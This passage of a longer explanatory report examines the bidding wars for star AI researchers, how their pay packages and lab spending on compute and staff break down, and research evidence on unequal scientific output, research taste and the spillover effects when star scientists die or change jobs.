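# Star AI researchers, the bidding wars for them, and whether money can buy AI breakthroughs

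## What it would mean for money to buy an AI breakthrough

In the summer of 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, hired Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old AI researcher who had dropped out of the University of Washington and worked at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025), citing the New York Times, reports that his contract was worth $250 million over four years, with up to $100 million in the first year. Meta recruited about twenty prominent researchers and executives that summer, many of them from OpenAI, Google, Apple and Anthropic.

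Most of them were star researchers, people whose output or reputation far exceeds that of most others in their field. Companies could buy these people's working hours, but it is much less clear whether the money bought, or could have bought, what the companies wanted: a better AI model than they would otherwise have built, or an idea that nobody had thought of yet.

### How the pay works

Little of a headline pay figure is cash. Axios' *Wizards, not workers, win AI's talent lottery* described Meta's offers to elite researchers as a generous salary plus a much larger amount in stock options that pay out over several years. A stock grant gives an employee shares, while a stock option gives the right to buy shares later at a price fixed today, so the option is worthless if the shares are then trading below that price. Grants and options vest, or become the employee's own, on a schedule often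 spread over four years, and anyone who leaves early loses whatever has not vested. A retention award is an extra grant to an existing employee that vests only if that person stays until a set date. Employers tend to give these awards when a rival is recruiting.

These terms explain some of the confusion over the prices. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had been offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. According to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, Andrew Bosworth of Meta told employees that the figure was real for some new hires but described total compensation. A signing bonus is paid for joining, while total compensation includes stock that a person may never collect. On an even four-year schedule, someone who quits after twelve months keeps a quarter of the stock. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*,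 mentions a researcher who joined Meta on a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion and left after a year.

### What a frontier lab does, and where its money goes

A frontier lab is an organisation, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains AI models at or near the best current performance. Training starts with pretraining, in which engineers adjust a neural network until it is good at predicting the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. The resulting model holds a lot of information but is a poor assistant. Engineers turn it into a product through post-training. They train it on examples of good answers, and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring procedure rewards successful attempts.

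Most of the work is experiments done before the final version of either stage. Researchers train small models to see whether a change in the data or the training recipe helps, repeat the promising changes at larger sizes, and then rehearse the big run in what the industry calls derisking runs. They are careful because the big run is expensive. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, estimates that OpenAI trained its model GPT-4.5 on between 40,000 and 100,000 top-end Nvidia chips for three to five and a half months. At about $2 per chip-hour, the middle of those ranges gives a cost of roughly $400 million for a single run.

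Even so, final runs are the smaller part of the cost. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, with 9.6% going to the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data, and models that were never released. They found the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax (22.6% of $141 million) and Z.ai (12.3% of $216 million). Final runs probably account for a somewhat higher share of actual computation than of spending, because failed jobs, debugging and waiting leave chips less busy during experiments. GPT-5's final run took less computing power than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks it likely that OpenAI used more to develop GPT-5 once the experiments are counted.

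A lab uses most of its research compute (the computing power for experiments and development rather than for serving users) to find out what works. Researchers call the ability to choose the right things to try "research taste", and it is a large part of what a lab hopes to get from a star.

Staff cost far less than chips. The spending of three companies for which Epoch AI could assemble figures breaks down as follows, in millions of dollars:

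| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for research and development | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Computing power for serving users | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | no separate figure | 48 | 72 |
| Everything else | 2,900, including staff | 86 | 48 |
| Total expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |

The Anthropic column is less reliable than the other two because it comes from press reports of the company's own year-end projections, while the others come from audited prospectuses. But the proportions are similar. Computing power accounted for 70% of spending at Anthropic, 57% at MiniMax and 62% at Z.ai.

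Anthropic's filings for its planned stock market listing give firmer numbers and show that it still spends far more on computing than on staff. In the third quarter of 2026, the company recorded $1.7 billion in employee compensation, which Kabir calculates as $106,920 per employee per month, or nearly $1.3 million a year. It spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the same quarter, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Total operating expenses were $17.5 billion, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, so pay made up about a tenth of them.

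Deitke's contract averages $62.5 million a year, which would cover about fifty Anthropic employees at the 2026 rate but is a little over 1% of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024.

### Breakthroughs and know-how

People who talk about buying breakthroughs often run together two kinds of knowledge that behave quite differently when somebody changes jobs.

A conceptual breakthrough is a new idea that changes what AI systems can do or how people build them. The reasoning model is a recent example. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. The longer the model worked, the better its answers tended to be, which gave labs a way to improve their systems without making the networks bigger.

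Know-how is practical knowledge of how to train models well, much of it unpublished and held by the people who did the work. One example is knowing how to raise chip utilisation, the fraction of a chip's theoretical speed that a training run achieves. Denain and Wu assume a range of 15% to 35% for pretraining. A team at the top of that range gets more than twice as much training out of the same rented hardware as a team at the bottom, with no new idea about what to train. It does this by splitting the network sensibly across thousands of chips, keeping data flowing to all of them, and recovering quickly when some fail. Few people have had the chance to learn this at full scale. Axios noted that a limited number of people have doctorates in AI, and far fewer have built the most advanced models.

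One researcher can bring both a new idea and the experience of making it work, but which of these an employer gets depends on when it hires that person. Trapit Bansal was a founding contributor to OpenAI's o1, work that was part of a conceptual breakthrough. When Meta hired Bansal in 2025, other companies were already selling reasoning models but Meta was not, and Axios reported that Bansal was expected to help it build a competitive one. The idea was public by then, but Meta lacked experience of making it work, which Bansal could plausibly bring.

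Know-how is easier to buy than a future breakthrough, because the buyer can see that the researcher's former employer has a working system and can reasonably hope for something similar. Its value falls, though, as others learn the same techniques. A lab that wants a new breakthrough has nothing to inspect, so it can only hire someone who has had a good idea before and hope for another. The chance of getting one depends on whether the person's past breakthroughs reflect lasting ability, luck or the colleagues they worked with.

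### Catching up, pulling ahead and speeding up the field

A sentence like "money can buy AI breakthroughs" could be true in at least three ways.

In the most modest sense, money buys a breakthrough by letting a lagging firm catch up. Meta was in this position in 2025. *Meta wants to speed its race to ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman, 2025) quoted one analyst who said that Meta was behind its competitors and another who thought its Llama models had "seemingly stalled" while rivals kept improving. A lagging firm has one great advantage, which is that other people have already found out what works. Sometimes it is enough for the firm to know that something is possible. It can also read their papers, listen to rumours, study how their models behave, or train its own model on the output of theirs (a practice called distillation).

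If catching up is cheaper, lagging firms should need fewer experiments and should put a larger share of their research compute into final training runs. Denain and Wu checked this against the three companies they studied. MiniMax fits, since its share is more than twice OpenAI's, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting over 13 million exchanges from the Claude models for distillation. Z.ai does not fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's. Much of the gap between MiniMax and OpenAI also comes from one family of video models whose cost is very uncertain, and without it MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive, and three companies are too few to settle the question. DeepSeek does offer some support for cheaper catch-up. As Epoch AI points out, the Chinese company came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute.

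Hiring is only one of these routes, which makes it hard to tell what stars are worth. A firm that spends heavily on recruiting and then closes the gap may have done so by distillation, by reading papers, or by buying more chips.

A more ambitious goal is to use money to put one firm ahead of all the others. Know-how from a rival is not enough, because the rival has it too, unless the firm combines know-how from several places or hires so many of the rival's people that the rival falters. Otherwise the firm needs something new. Epoch AI expects capabilities that appear at the frontier to be widely available in less than a year. If that is right, a single breakthrough gives a firm a lead of some months, which can be worth a great deal commercially, but the firm must keep making breakthroughs to stay in front.

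Buying a breakthrough could also mean speeding up the whole field. When a researcher leaves OpenAI for Meta, the total number of AI researchers stays the same. The field gains only if the researcher gets more done in the new job, perhaps with more chips, or if the move spreads methods that one lab had kept to itself, or if the high salaries draw talented people from other subjects. The field can also lose, because teams break up in the middle of projects, new arrivals spend months learning unfamiliar systems, and labs that fear losing people may become more secretive, even internally.

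Evidence for one of these claims need not support the others. If Meta had matched the best models within a year of its hiring spree, that would be decent evidence that know-how travels with people. It would be almost no evidence that Meta could find the next idea first, and none that the whole field had sped up, since OpenAI might have slowed down by as much as Meta sped up. High pay could also speed up the whole field by bringing in new people, yet leave every firm that paid it in the same rank at the end of the year because each new idea leaked within months. A chief executive would consider that money wasted, even though someone forecasting AI progress would consider the effect large.

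### Why the answer matters for forecasts

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. How soon it might arrive depends partly on what limits AI research, and there are three main candidates.

If the bottleneck is computing power, and researchers have plenty of good ideas but too few chips to test them on, money can buy progress fairly directly, and companies plan to spend a great deal. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending around $50 billion on compute in 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic has signed commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all of it for computing power and infrastructure. If compute is the bottleneck, forecasters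 can learn a lot from investment plans, and a collapse in funding would badly delay progress.

Another is insight. If progress depends on ideas that only a handful of people are likely to have, more funding mostly raises those people's pay and shortens the wait only a little. High salaries may attract gifted physicists and mathematicians, and a rich lab can free its best researchers from other duties. But these effects take years, and a forecast that extrapolated from spending would predict a breakthrough too early. The forecast would also be less certain, because nobody has a good way to predict when a rare idea will turn up.

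The third candidate is organisation, meaning a lab's ability to get clever people and expensive machines working together on the right things. Spending has had mixed results here and can do harm. Altman predicted that Meta's recruiting would cause "very deep cultural problems", though he was hardly neutral, since he ran the company losing the staff. In August 2025 Meta reorganised its AI staff into four groups, and Daniel Newman, an analyst Goldman interviewed, expected the new team to need time to adjust before it built more competitive models. If organisation is the limit, the field's speed depends on how much of the talent and hardware is in well-run labs, and a bidding war could raise or lower that share.

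The three surely interact, since an idea is worth little until someone has the chips to test it. Computing power may also be starting to produce insight. Rijo reports that Anthropic warns in its amended prospectus that it may soon meet its safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". If AI systems come to supply good research ideas and test them, a lab could buy insight by buying chips, and the scarcity that made Deitke worth $250 million would not last.

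## How unequal researchers' output is, and why

In most sciences, a small minority of researchers write a large share of the papers. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, meaning that a few very large values make up much of the total. A firm that pays one person as much as fifty ordinary employees is betting that AI research is equally lopsided, and that it can tell in advance who will be at the top. Evidence that researchers differ enormously goes back a century, but the evidence that anyone can predict who next year's top researchers will be is much weaker.

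### Counting papers

In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted the papers that 6,891 authors listed in *Chemical Abstracts* had published between 1907 and 1916. The number of authors with n papers fell roughly as 1/n², so for every 100 chemists with one paper there were about 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten.

The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, or about 1.645. Its first term represents authors with only one paper, so they make up 1/1.645, or 61%, of all authors. Only about 6% have ten papers or more, but if nobody writes more than 300, that 6% account for 55% of all the names on the papers.

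Later data fit Lotka's law less neatly. *Publish or perish*, by Fronczak, Fronczak and Hołyst, counted the papers of more than three million authors from 1969 to 2004 in INSPEC, a database covering physics, electrical engineering and computing. No single exponent fitted. The number of authors with n papers fell as 1/n^1.67 at low and middling counts and as 1/n^2.87 at extreme ones, where the drop is faster than Lotka's law implies. A lognormal curve also fitted the data well, and there is a simple argument for why it should.

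### Why small advantages multiply

William Shockley, who had shared the 1956 Nobel Prize in physics for work on the transistor, made that argument in 1957. He had studied the publications of 88 research staff at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States and found that they followed a lognormal distribution. His explanation was that a researcher has to do several different things to get a paper out, and that failing at any one of them wastes the others. He listed eight:

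- thinking of a good problem
- working on it effectively
- recognising a worthwhile result
- knowing when to stop and write it up
- writing adequately
- learning from criticism
- having the determination to submit the paper
- persisting with changes until a journal accepts it

If these abilities multiply, small differences in each produce a large difference in output. Somebody who is 50% better than a colleague on all eight produces about 26 times as much (1.5^8). An interviewer who tested the two on any single skill would see only a modest gap.

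The lognormal shape arises because logarithms turn a product into a sum. If output is F1 × F2 × … × F8, then log output is log F1 + log F2 + … + log F8. A sum of many independent quantities of similar size tends towards the bell-shaped normal distribution (the central limit theorem), so log output is roughly normal, which by definition makes output roughly lognormal. On the ordinary scale, the distribution has a hump of modest producers on the left and a long tail to the right.

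The argument is approximate, because eight factors are not many and abilities are probably not independent, but it gives a rough idea of how rare stars should be. Suppose that being one standard deviation above average on a factor means being 50% better at it. Someone that good at all eight is 8/√8, or about 2.8, standard deviations above average in log output. About one researcher in 430 would reach that level. If people who are good at one of these things tend to be good at the others, there are more such researchers, and also more who produce almost nothing.

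A common measure of the spread is the ratio of output between researchers at the 90th and 10th percentiles. If that ratio is 10 and the log of output is normally distributed, the two percentiles lie 1.28 standard deviations either side of the mean, so the standard deviation of log output, σ, is ln 10 / 2.56, or 0.90. The top slice of researchers then produces a share Φ(σ − z) of total output, where z is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which the slice begins and Φ gives the proportion of a standard normal distribution below a given point. The top 1% (z = 2.33) produce about 8% of the total, and the top 10% (z = 1.28) produce about 35%.

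### Productivity apart from resources

Paper counts reflect both researchers' ability and their resources. A biologist with a large grant and thirty assistants will publish more than an equally able colleague with neither, but a company that hires that biologist does not get the grant or the assistants.

Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025), in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, tried to separate researchers' productivity from their resources without counting papers. They model a researcher's output as α × B^γ × R^(1−γ), where B is research funding, R is research time, and γ is how heavily that person's work depends on funding. Productivity, α, is how much the person gets out of given inputs. To estimate it, they used a survey of 4,003 professors at major American universities and research institutions. The survey asked how low a salary the professors would accept in exchange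 for an extra $250,000 or $1 million of guaranteed research funding over five years, or for having no administrative duties. It also asked what salary they would want in return for 20 more hours of duties a month.

The idea is that someone who would give up a lot of salary for a grant expects to do a lot with it. People also differ in how much they care about money and free time, so the model estimates those preferences from the professors' backgrounds and circumstances and attributes the remaining differences to productivity. The median professor would give up about 10 cents of salary for a dollar of research funding.

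Within broad fields, the professor at the 90th percentile came out about 52 times as productive as the one at the 10th. After controls for narrower field and other differences between people, the ratio was about 29. For comparison, studies of manufacturing firms usually find ratios between 1.5 and 5. If productivity were exactly lognormal and everybody had the same resources, these ratios would divide up total output as follows:

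| 90th-to-10th percentile ratio | Share of top 1% | Share of top 10% | Share of bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 35% | 18% |
| 29 | 16% | 51% | 9% |
| 52 | 22% | 60% | 6% |

The larger ratios are probably too high, and Bertolotti and his co-authors call their estimates plausible upper bounds. The survey questions were hypothetical, so professors' answers didn't affect their salaries. Only about 3% of recipients completed the survey, although their grants and publications were similar to those of the rest. More fundamentally, the method measures what researchers believe about their own productivity, so a mediocre but confident researcher would look like a star. However, professors with higher estimates did publish more and receive more citations, and the 90th-to-10th percentile ratio for field-adjusted citations in the same sample was 56. I would be surprised if the true ratio were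 as low as it is among factories.

Productivity explained a little under half (46%) of the variation in output between researchers. The most productive researchers also tended to have more funding and time, but the relationship was loose. Bertolotti and colleagues calculate that reallocating the same funding and duties could raise total scientific output by at most about 160%. This is encouraging for a rich lab, which can give able researchers more to work with, provided it can identify them.

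### How long the tail is

In 2012 the management researchers Ernest O'Boyle and Herman Aguinis argued in *The Best and the Rest* that output is extremely unequal in many kinds of work. Using 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, they compared how well each sample fitted a normal distribution, which personnel managers had long assumed, and a power law, the family that includes Lotka's 1/n². The power law fitted better in 94% of the samples. O'Boyle and Aguinis concluded that a small group of stars produces much of the output, and that it is a mistake for firms to manage for the average employee.

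James Beck, Adam Beatty and Paul Sackett objected in 2014 that some ways of measuring performance create skew by themselves. Researchers' performance, for instance, was measured by counting their articles in leading journals. Most people who publish in those journals do so only once or twice, and nobody in the sample can score below one, so the distribution will be skewed whatever the underlying abilities look like.

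Another problem is that many lopsided curves can fit the data better than a normal distribution does, so passing that test is weak evidence for any one of them. Aguinis returned to the question in 2017 with Harry Joo and Kyle Bradley, and they compared how well several curves fit 229 samples. In three-quarters of the samples, the curve that fit best had an exponential tail, which is heavier than a normal distribution's but thins out faster than a power law's.

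Work on scientists points the same way. Delabays and Tyloo (2022), in *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of the Number of Papers within Scientific Journals*, counted how many papers each author had published in each of 14 journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *The Lancet*. They fitted a power law to each journal, generated 5,000 artificial data sets from the fitted law, and checked whether the real data plausibly belonged among them. The power law failed this test for all 14 journals. A power law with a cutoff, which bends downwards at high counts, passed for three journals, and a related curve passed for two others. None of the curves they tested this way fitted the remaining nine, and they had already discarded the lognormal as a poor match. The lognormal had worked well for INSPEC, but INSPEC is a whole database rather than a single journal.

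The shape of the distribution affects how much the very best researcher is worth. If the number of people above a given level of output halves each time that level doubles, which is roughly Lotka's power law, the best researcher typically produces twice as much as the second best. Bertolotti and colleagues also found a power law among the most productive professors they studied, but it was steeper. Doubling the level left between a quarter and an eighth as many people, which typically puts the best 26% to 41% ahead of the second best. In a lognormal population of 10,000 where the 90th-percentile researcher produces 10 times as much as the 10th-percentile one, the lead is only about 17%. A star is worth many ordinary researchers under all of these distributions, but only the first gives a firm much reason to insist on a particular star when another is available for half the price.

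### Talent, luck and picking winners

In 2016 Roberta Sinatra and colleagues published *Quantifying the Evolution of Individual Scientific Impact*, which models how far a scientist's past work predicts later work. They found that a scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. Scientists tend to have their greatest hits fairly early in their careers because they publish more papers in those years, and so have more chances at a hit.

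In their model, the number of citations a paper has collected after ten years is Q × p. Luck, p, covers everything that varies from one paper to the next, and every scientist draws it from the same distribution. Q is specific to each scientist and stays about the same throughout a career. With the same luck, a scientist with a higher Q gets more citations. On this view, stars are real, and their ability does not peak at 30 or decline with age.

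High-Q researchers are still hard to spot. Suppose, for illustration, that one standard deviation of luck multiplies a paper's citations by 2.7 and one standard deviation of Q multiplies them by 1.65, which makes luck twice as variable on a log scale. Then Q accounts for only 20% of the variation between single papers by different people. If a newcomer writes a paper with ten times the typical number of citations, the best guess is that the newcomer's Q is about 1.6 times the typical value. Averaging over several papers helps because the luck cancels out. Q accounts for half the variation in averages of four papers and 80% in averages of sixteen. But sixteen papers take years to write and their citations take another ten years to arrive, so this evidence doesn't exist yet for someone as young as Matt Deitke, who was 24 when Meta hired him.

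Even a firm that knew everyone's Q would often be disappointed by its hires. With the same numbers, a scientist whose Q is twice a colleague's has only a 69% chance of writing the better-cited paper next time. A firm looking for a breakthrough cares about the best result, which depends on the number of attempts as well as on who makes them. The best of ten papers by the scientist with twice the Q is typically about as well cited as the best of fifty papers by five ordinary scientists.

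A frontier lab can't always make more attempts at something new by hiring five ordinary people instead of one star, because each attempt can use a great deal of research compute. Five people with enough chips for ten experiments can still run only ten. The fewer attempts a lab can make, the more it gains from someone who gets more out of each one.

Q may reflect more than talent. Sinatra and her colleagues inferred it from citations, and scientists cite famous people at famous institutions more readily. Q could stay constant partly because a person's reputation, laboratory and collaborators stay the same. A company that hires the person gets the reputation but may not get the laboratory or the collaborators.

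### Success that feeds on itself

Sociologists have two main explanations for unequal output. The first, the "sacred spark" hypothesis, is that scientists differ greatly in ability and motivation from the start. The second, cumulative advantage, is that early success brings grants, good students and invitations, which bring more success, so that scientists who began almost equal end up with very unequal output. Sociologists also call this the Matthew effect, after the line in Matthew's Gospel about giving more to those who already have.

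Differences in talent and cumulative advantage can both contribute, and the available data don't separate them well. Fronczak and colleagues followed scientists who had published over at least 18 years, grouping them by the year of their first paper. Early in their careers, the paper counts in each group followed a nearly exponential curve, but by the eighteenth year they had a clearly heavy tail. Cumulative advantage predicts this change, but stable differences in talent could also produce some of it, because scientists with only a few papers each have had little chance to show how much they differ.

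Delabays and Tyloo also favour cumulative advantage. They cite earlier evidence that a journal is more likely to accept a paper if one of its authors has already published there. Their model also accounts for careers ending, which stops the advantage from growing forever and would explain why the tails are thinner than a power law's. Bertolotti's group could not tell how much of the productivity gap they found came from fixed ability and how much from advantages researchers had gained during their careers.

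The kind of advantage a star has matters to an employer. Skill and judgement built up over a decade will probably carry over to a new job, however the star acquired them, but priority access to a university's equipment will not. The ability to attract other good people might even be worth more at a new employer.

Joint authorship also makes individual output hard to measure. When a hundred people sign a paper, a simple count credits each of them with a whole paper. Delabays and Tyloo's counts for two physics journals therefore have spikes where many authors have the same number of papers, because they all belonged to ATLAS or CMS, two enormous particle physics experiments at CERN, near Geneva. Petersen, Wang and Stanley (2009), in *Methods for measuring the citations and productivity of scientists across time*, instead divided each paper and its citations equally among its authors. They admit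 that equal shares give too little to whoever did most of the work and too much to everyone else, but without better records there was no obvious alternative. Frontier AI models are also the work of large teams, and an outsider cannot tell from the list of contributors who had the decisive idea.

Finally, the number of papers a researcher publishes is a poor measure of breakthroughs. Researchers under pressure to publish can split one finding into several papers, and someone who writes forty competent papers may never change how others work. Citations are a better guide to influence, but they favor work that many people can use immediately. Neither measure captures unpublished know-how.

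### Research taste in AI labs

AI labs would most like to measure research taste, but the evidence on it consists of a few people's guesses. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts how AI will develop, has collected some of them.

For *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) asked eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster a company's research would go if everyone there were as good as its best person, rather than its median person. The median answer was 6.25 times. They had guessed 4 before they saw the replies. Better choice of experiments accounted for a factor of 3.25, which leaves about 1.9 for everything else.

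No company can buy that speedup, because no company starts with only median people, and none could hire only the best. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that replacing a real mix of staff with an all-star one would give a speedup of about 2.5 times. A single hire would give a firm a small part of that speedup.

The group's later forecasting model, introduced in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), treats research taste as a separate variable. It assumes that taste is lognormally distributed among human researchers, with a median of 1 and a 99.9th percentile of 3.7. In the model, then, the best researcher in a thousand gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher.

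This spread is narrow compared with the earlier figures. It implies a 90th-to-10th percentile ratio of about 3, whereas Bertolotti's group found 29 among professors. The two figures don't really conflict, because taste is only one part of output, something like one or two of Shockley's eight factors, and labs have already turned away most of the people who would have been at the bottom. But the professors' figure is probably the wrong one for justifying an AI researcher's pay.

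The project also surveyed 12 people on how far top researchers exceed others in taste. One of the model's developers cited the survey when a reader doubted that taste keeps growing by the same factor with each standard deviation. The answers suggested that it does, at least among humans. The factor per standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top was 1.01 times the factor between the median and the top if respondents were thinking of a pool of 1,000 researchers, and 0.95 times if the pool was 100. The developer advised taking this "with a huge grain of salt". The respondents were estimating a quantity that nobody has measured, and they may well have had the same few famous colleagues in mind.

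Even so, the top-to-median ratio matters to the forecast. Three quantities determine whether progress would keep accelerating once AI systems did all the research and only their taste improved: this ratio, how quickly AI systems gain taste, and how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With the median settings, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of the simulations, each doubling takes less time than the one before. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* states that many of its settings are intuitive guesses.

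The same model oddly implies that a star is hardly worth a bidding war. It calculates research effort by multiplying the rate at which a company can run experiments by the average taste of its researchers. If a company with 1,000 researchers replaces a median one with someone at the 99.9th percentile, research effort rises by about a quarter of 1%. A reader objected that the best few people must add more than this because they set research directions for everyone else. A developer replied that the team had meant to replace the simple average but had run out of time. A star's value to a lab depends heavily on this influence over colleagues, which the model leaves out. A researcher who improves the choices of a hundred colleagues could matter far more than one who only chooses well alone.

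## What changes when a star leaves or arrives

A star who helps colleagues do better work could be worth much more to an employer than his or her own work alone. Economists call one researcher's effect on others' output a spillover. Spillovers are hard to measure because stars choose where they work. A biology department that flourishes after hiring a famous scientist may already have been improving, which may be why the scientist came. Likewise, a lab that declines after its best people leave may have lost them because they saw the decline coming.

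Economists have therefore studied cases where a star left for reasons unrelated to how the colleagues' research was going, such as a sudden death. They measure how much the colleagues' output changed afterwards and subtract the change over the same years among similar scientists who did not lose a star. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that changed both groups' output equally, such as growth in the number of journals. Voluntary moves are a weaker test because people choose them, but they are closer to what AI companies pay for.

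### What collaborators lose

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) started from 10,349 elite American life scientists, about 5% of the profession, who stood out for their funding, citations, patents or prizes. Of these, 112 died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still active in research. They had 5,267 coauthors on the faculties of American medical schools, an average of 47 each. For 96% of these coauthors, Azoulay and his colleagues found a counterpart of similar age and output whose own star collaborator was still alive.

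After the death, the coauthors' output fell by 8.2% relative to their counterparts'. Output was measured as a count of papers, with more weight for those in journals whose articles attract more citations. The coauthors would have written some of the lost papers with the star, but their output excluding joint papers still fell by 5.3%. The fall took three or four years to become statistically clear, and there was no sign of recovery. The team found no such effect when it repeated the analysis with invented dates of death for the comparison scientists.

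Across 47 coauthors, a loss of 5.3% to 8.2% equals the output of two and a half to four average coauthors. Only about 12% of the coauthors, or roughly six people, worked at the star's university, so its share of this loss was less than half of one coauthor's output. The rest of the spillover had been going to other employers, which did not pay the star.

Stalled joint projects do not seem to explain the loss. The average pair had not published together for nine years, and coauthors who had worked with the star often or recently did not lose significantly more than the others. Nor does the loss seem to come from losing the star's help in getting grants. It was no larger when the star had ties to the panels that award money at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. It was also no larger for the star's former students, whom the star would presumably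 have helped most.

Shared subject matter made more difference. The estimates imply that the quarter of coauthors whose papers shared the most keywords with the star's lost about 17% of their output, compared with 6% or 7% for the rest. Coauthors of the most cited stars also seem to have lost more than other coauthors, although that evidence is weaker. Coauthors of the best-funded stars did not. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the coauthors mainly lost a source of ideas, though they cannot rule out that some kinds of favour, such as a word with a journal editor, also mattered.

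Coauthors at the star's own institution fared no worse than coauthors elsewhere. This may help explain why the economist Fabian Waldinger, in a 2012 study that seems to contradict this one, found no fall in output among the department colleagues of distinguished scientists dismissed from German universities by the Nazi government. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl suggest in *How stars matter* (2017) that the results differ because scientists worked in teams much less in the 1930s. The choice of colleagues may also matter. Waldinger followed people in the same department, many of whom would have worked on other problems, whereas Azoulay's team followed people who had worked on the same problem as the star at least once.

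A star's helpfulness to colleagues may also matter, though an employer that ranks candidates by citations would not see it. Oettl studied the deaths of eminent immunologists and judged how helpful each had been by how often other scientists thanked them in print. Coauthors who lost a highly helpful colleague kept publishing as many papers as before, but of lower quality.

### Outsiders move in

Losing a star is not always bad for the field. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin followed whole subfields instead of individual coauthors, using a larger set of 452 deaths, 185 of them sudden. They took each paper on which a star was the senior author in the last five years of life and used the search software of PubMed, a medical database, to find every article with similar content. They counted each cluster of articles as one subfield. This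 gave 3,076 subfields that had lost a star and 31,142 similar ones whose star was still alive.

After the death, papers by the star's collaborators in these subfields fell by 20.7%, but papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Since collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, total activity if anything rose slightly.

The 20.7% fall is probably larger than the 8.2% in the earlier study because it covers only work in the star's narrow subfield, while the earlier figure covers a coauthor's publications on any subject. Many collaborators seem to have moved to other topics rather than stopped working.

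Most of the newcomers had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They took up its central problems, but they drew on more recent research and mostly did not cite the dead star. The increase was largest among papers that later became very highly cited. Few of the stars had held positions that would have let them keep newcomers out, since in their last five years only three of the 452 sat on an NIH grant panel and another three edited journals. Because the newcomers arrived mainly in subfields that had lost an especially eminent scientist, Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a famous name.

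The newcomers shifted work into the subfield from other areas without publishing more in total, so the deaths changed the direction of research more than its amount. If something similar happens in AI, a star with a strong view of how to build better systems could help a lab progress faster on one approach but make it slower to notice another. But a biologist with a new approach can apply for a grant, while an employee of a frontier lab needs the lab's chips. Azoulay and his co-authors expect access rules to tend to favour insiders in fields with expensive, specialised equipment, and they leave open whether their findings apply to industrial research.

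### People compared with buildings

Germany in the 1930s and 1940s provides the nearest thing to a historical test of whether people or capital matter more to research. The Nazi government began dismissing Jewish scholars and political opponents from universities in 1933, and Allied bombers later destroyed many university buildings. Neither the dismissals nor the bombing depended on how well a department's research was going. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared how the two kinds of loss affected the output of science departments.

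| Loss to a department | Fall in output soon afterwards | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of its human capital | 0.2 standard deviations | The fall persisted |
| 10% of its physical capital | 0.05 standard deviations | The fall did not persist |

A standard deviation measures how widely departments differ. If their output followed a normal distribution, a department in the middle of the ranking would fall to about the 42nd percentile after losing a tenth of its people, and to about the 48th after losing a tenth of its buildings.

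Dismissing stars did much more damage than dismissing other scientists because, in Waldinger's account, stars are key to attracting other successful scientists. This also explains how a department could decline for decades even though the remaining scientists got no worse. They eventually retired or moved, and the department could no longer hire equally good replacements, though it could still put up a new building if it had the money. In a summary for the London School of Economics, Waldinger suggested that a university or country wanting more research output might do well to spend money on attracting high-quality scientists.

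That advice goes beyond the evidence, which concerns departments that lost people, and it would be rash to apply the four-to-one ratio to AI. Much of the science of the time needed little equipment, and a mathematician could keep working in a borrowed room. A frontier lab that lost a tenth of its research chips would immediately have to run about a tenth fewer experiments. The long-run result seems more likely to apply to AI. A lab with enough money can rent or buy more chips, just as universities rebuilt their laboratories, but a reputation as the place where the best people work may take much longer to restore.

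The German comparison is also between equal percentage changes, which can cost very different amounts. Adding 10% to Anthropic's pay bill in the third quarter of 2026 would have cost $170 million, while adding 10% to its computing bill would have cost nearly $1 billion. Even if 10% more chips now does more for research than 10% more talent, the talent could still be better value. But 10% more pay may not bring 10% more talent, particularly if most of the money goes to people the company already employs.

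### The recruits a star attracts

Agrawal and colleagues studied what happened to departments that hired a star. Their data covered 140 evolutionary biology departments in the United States and Canada from 1980 to 2008. They defined stars as scientists in the top tenth of the field by papers published, weighted by citations. From 1985 onwards, 106 of the departments recruited at least one star and the other 34 recruited none.

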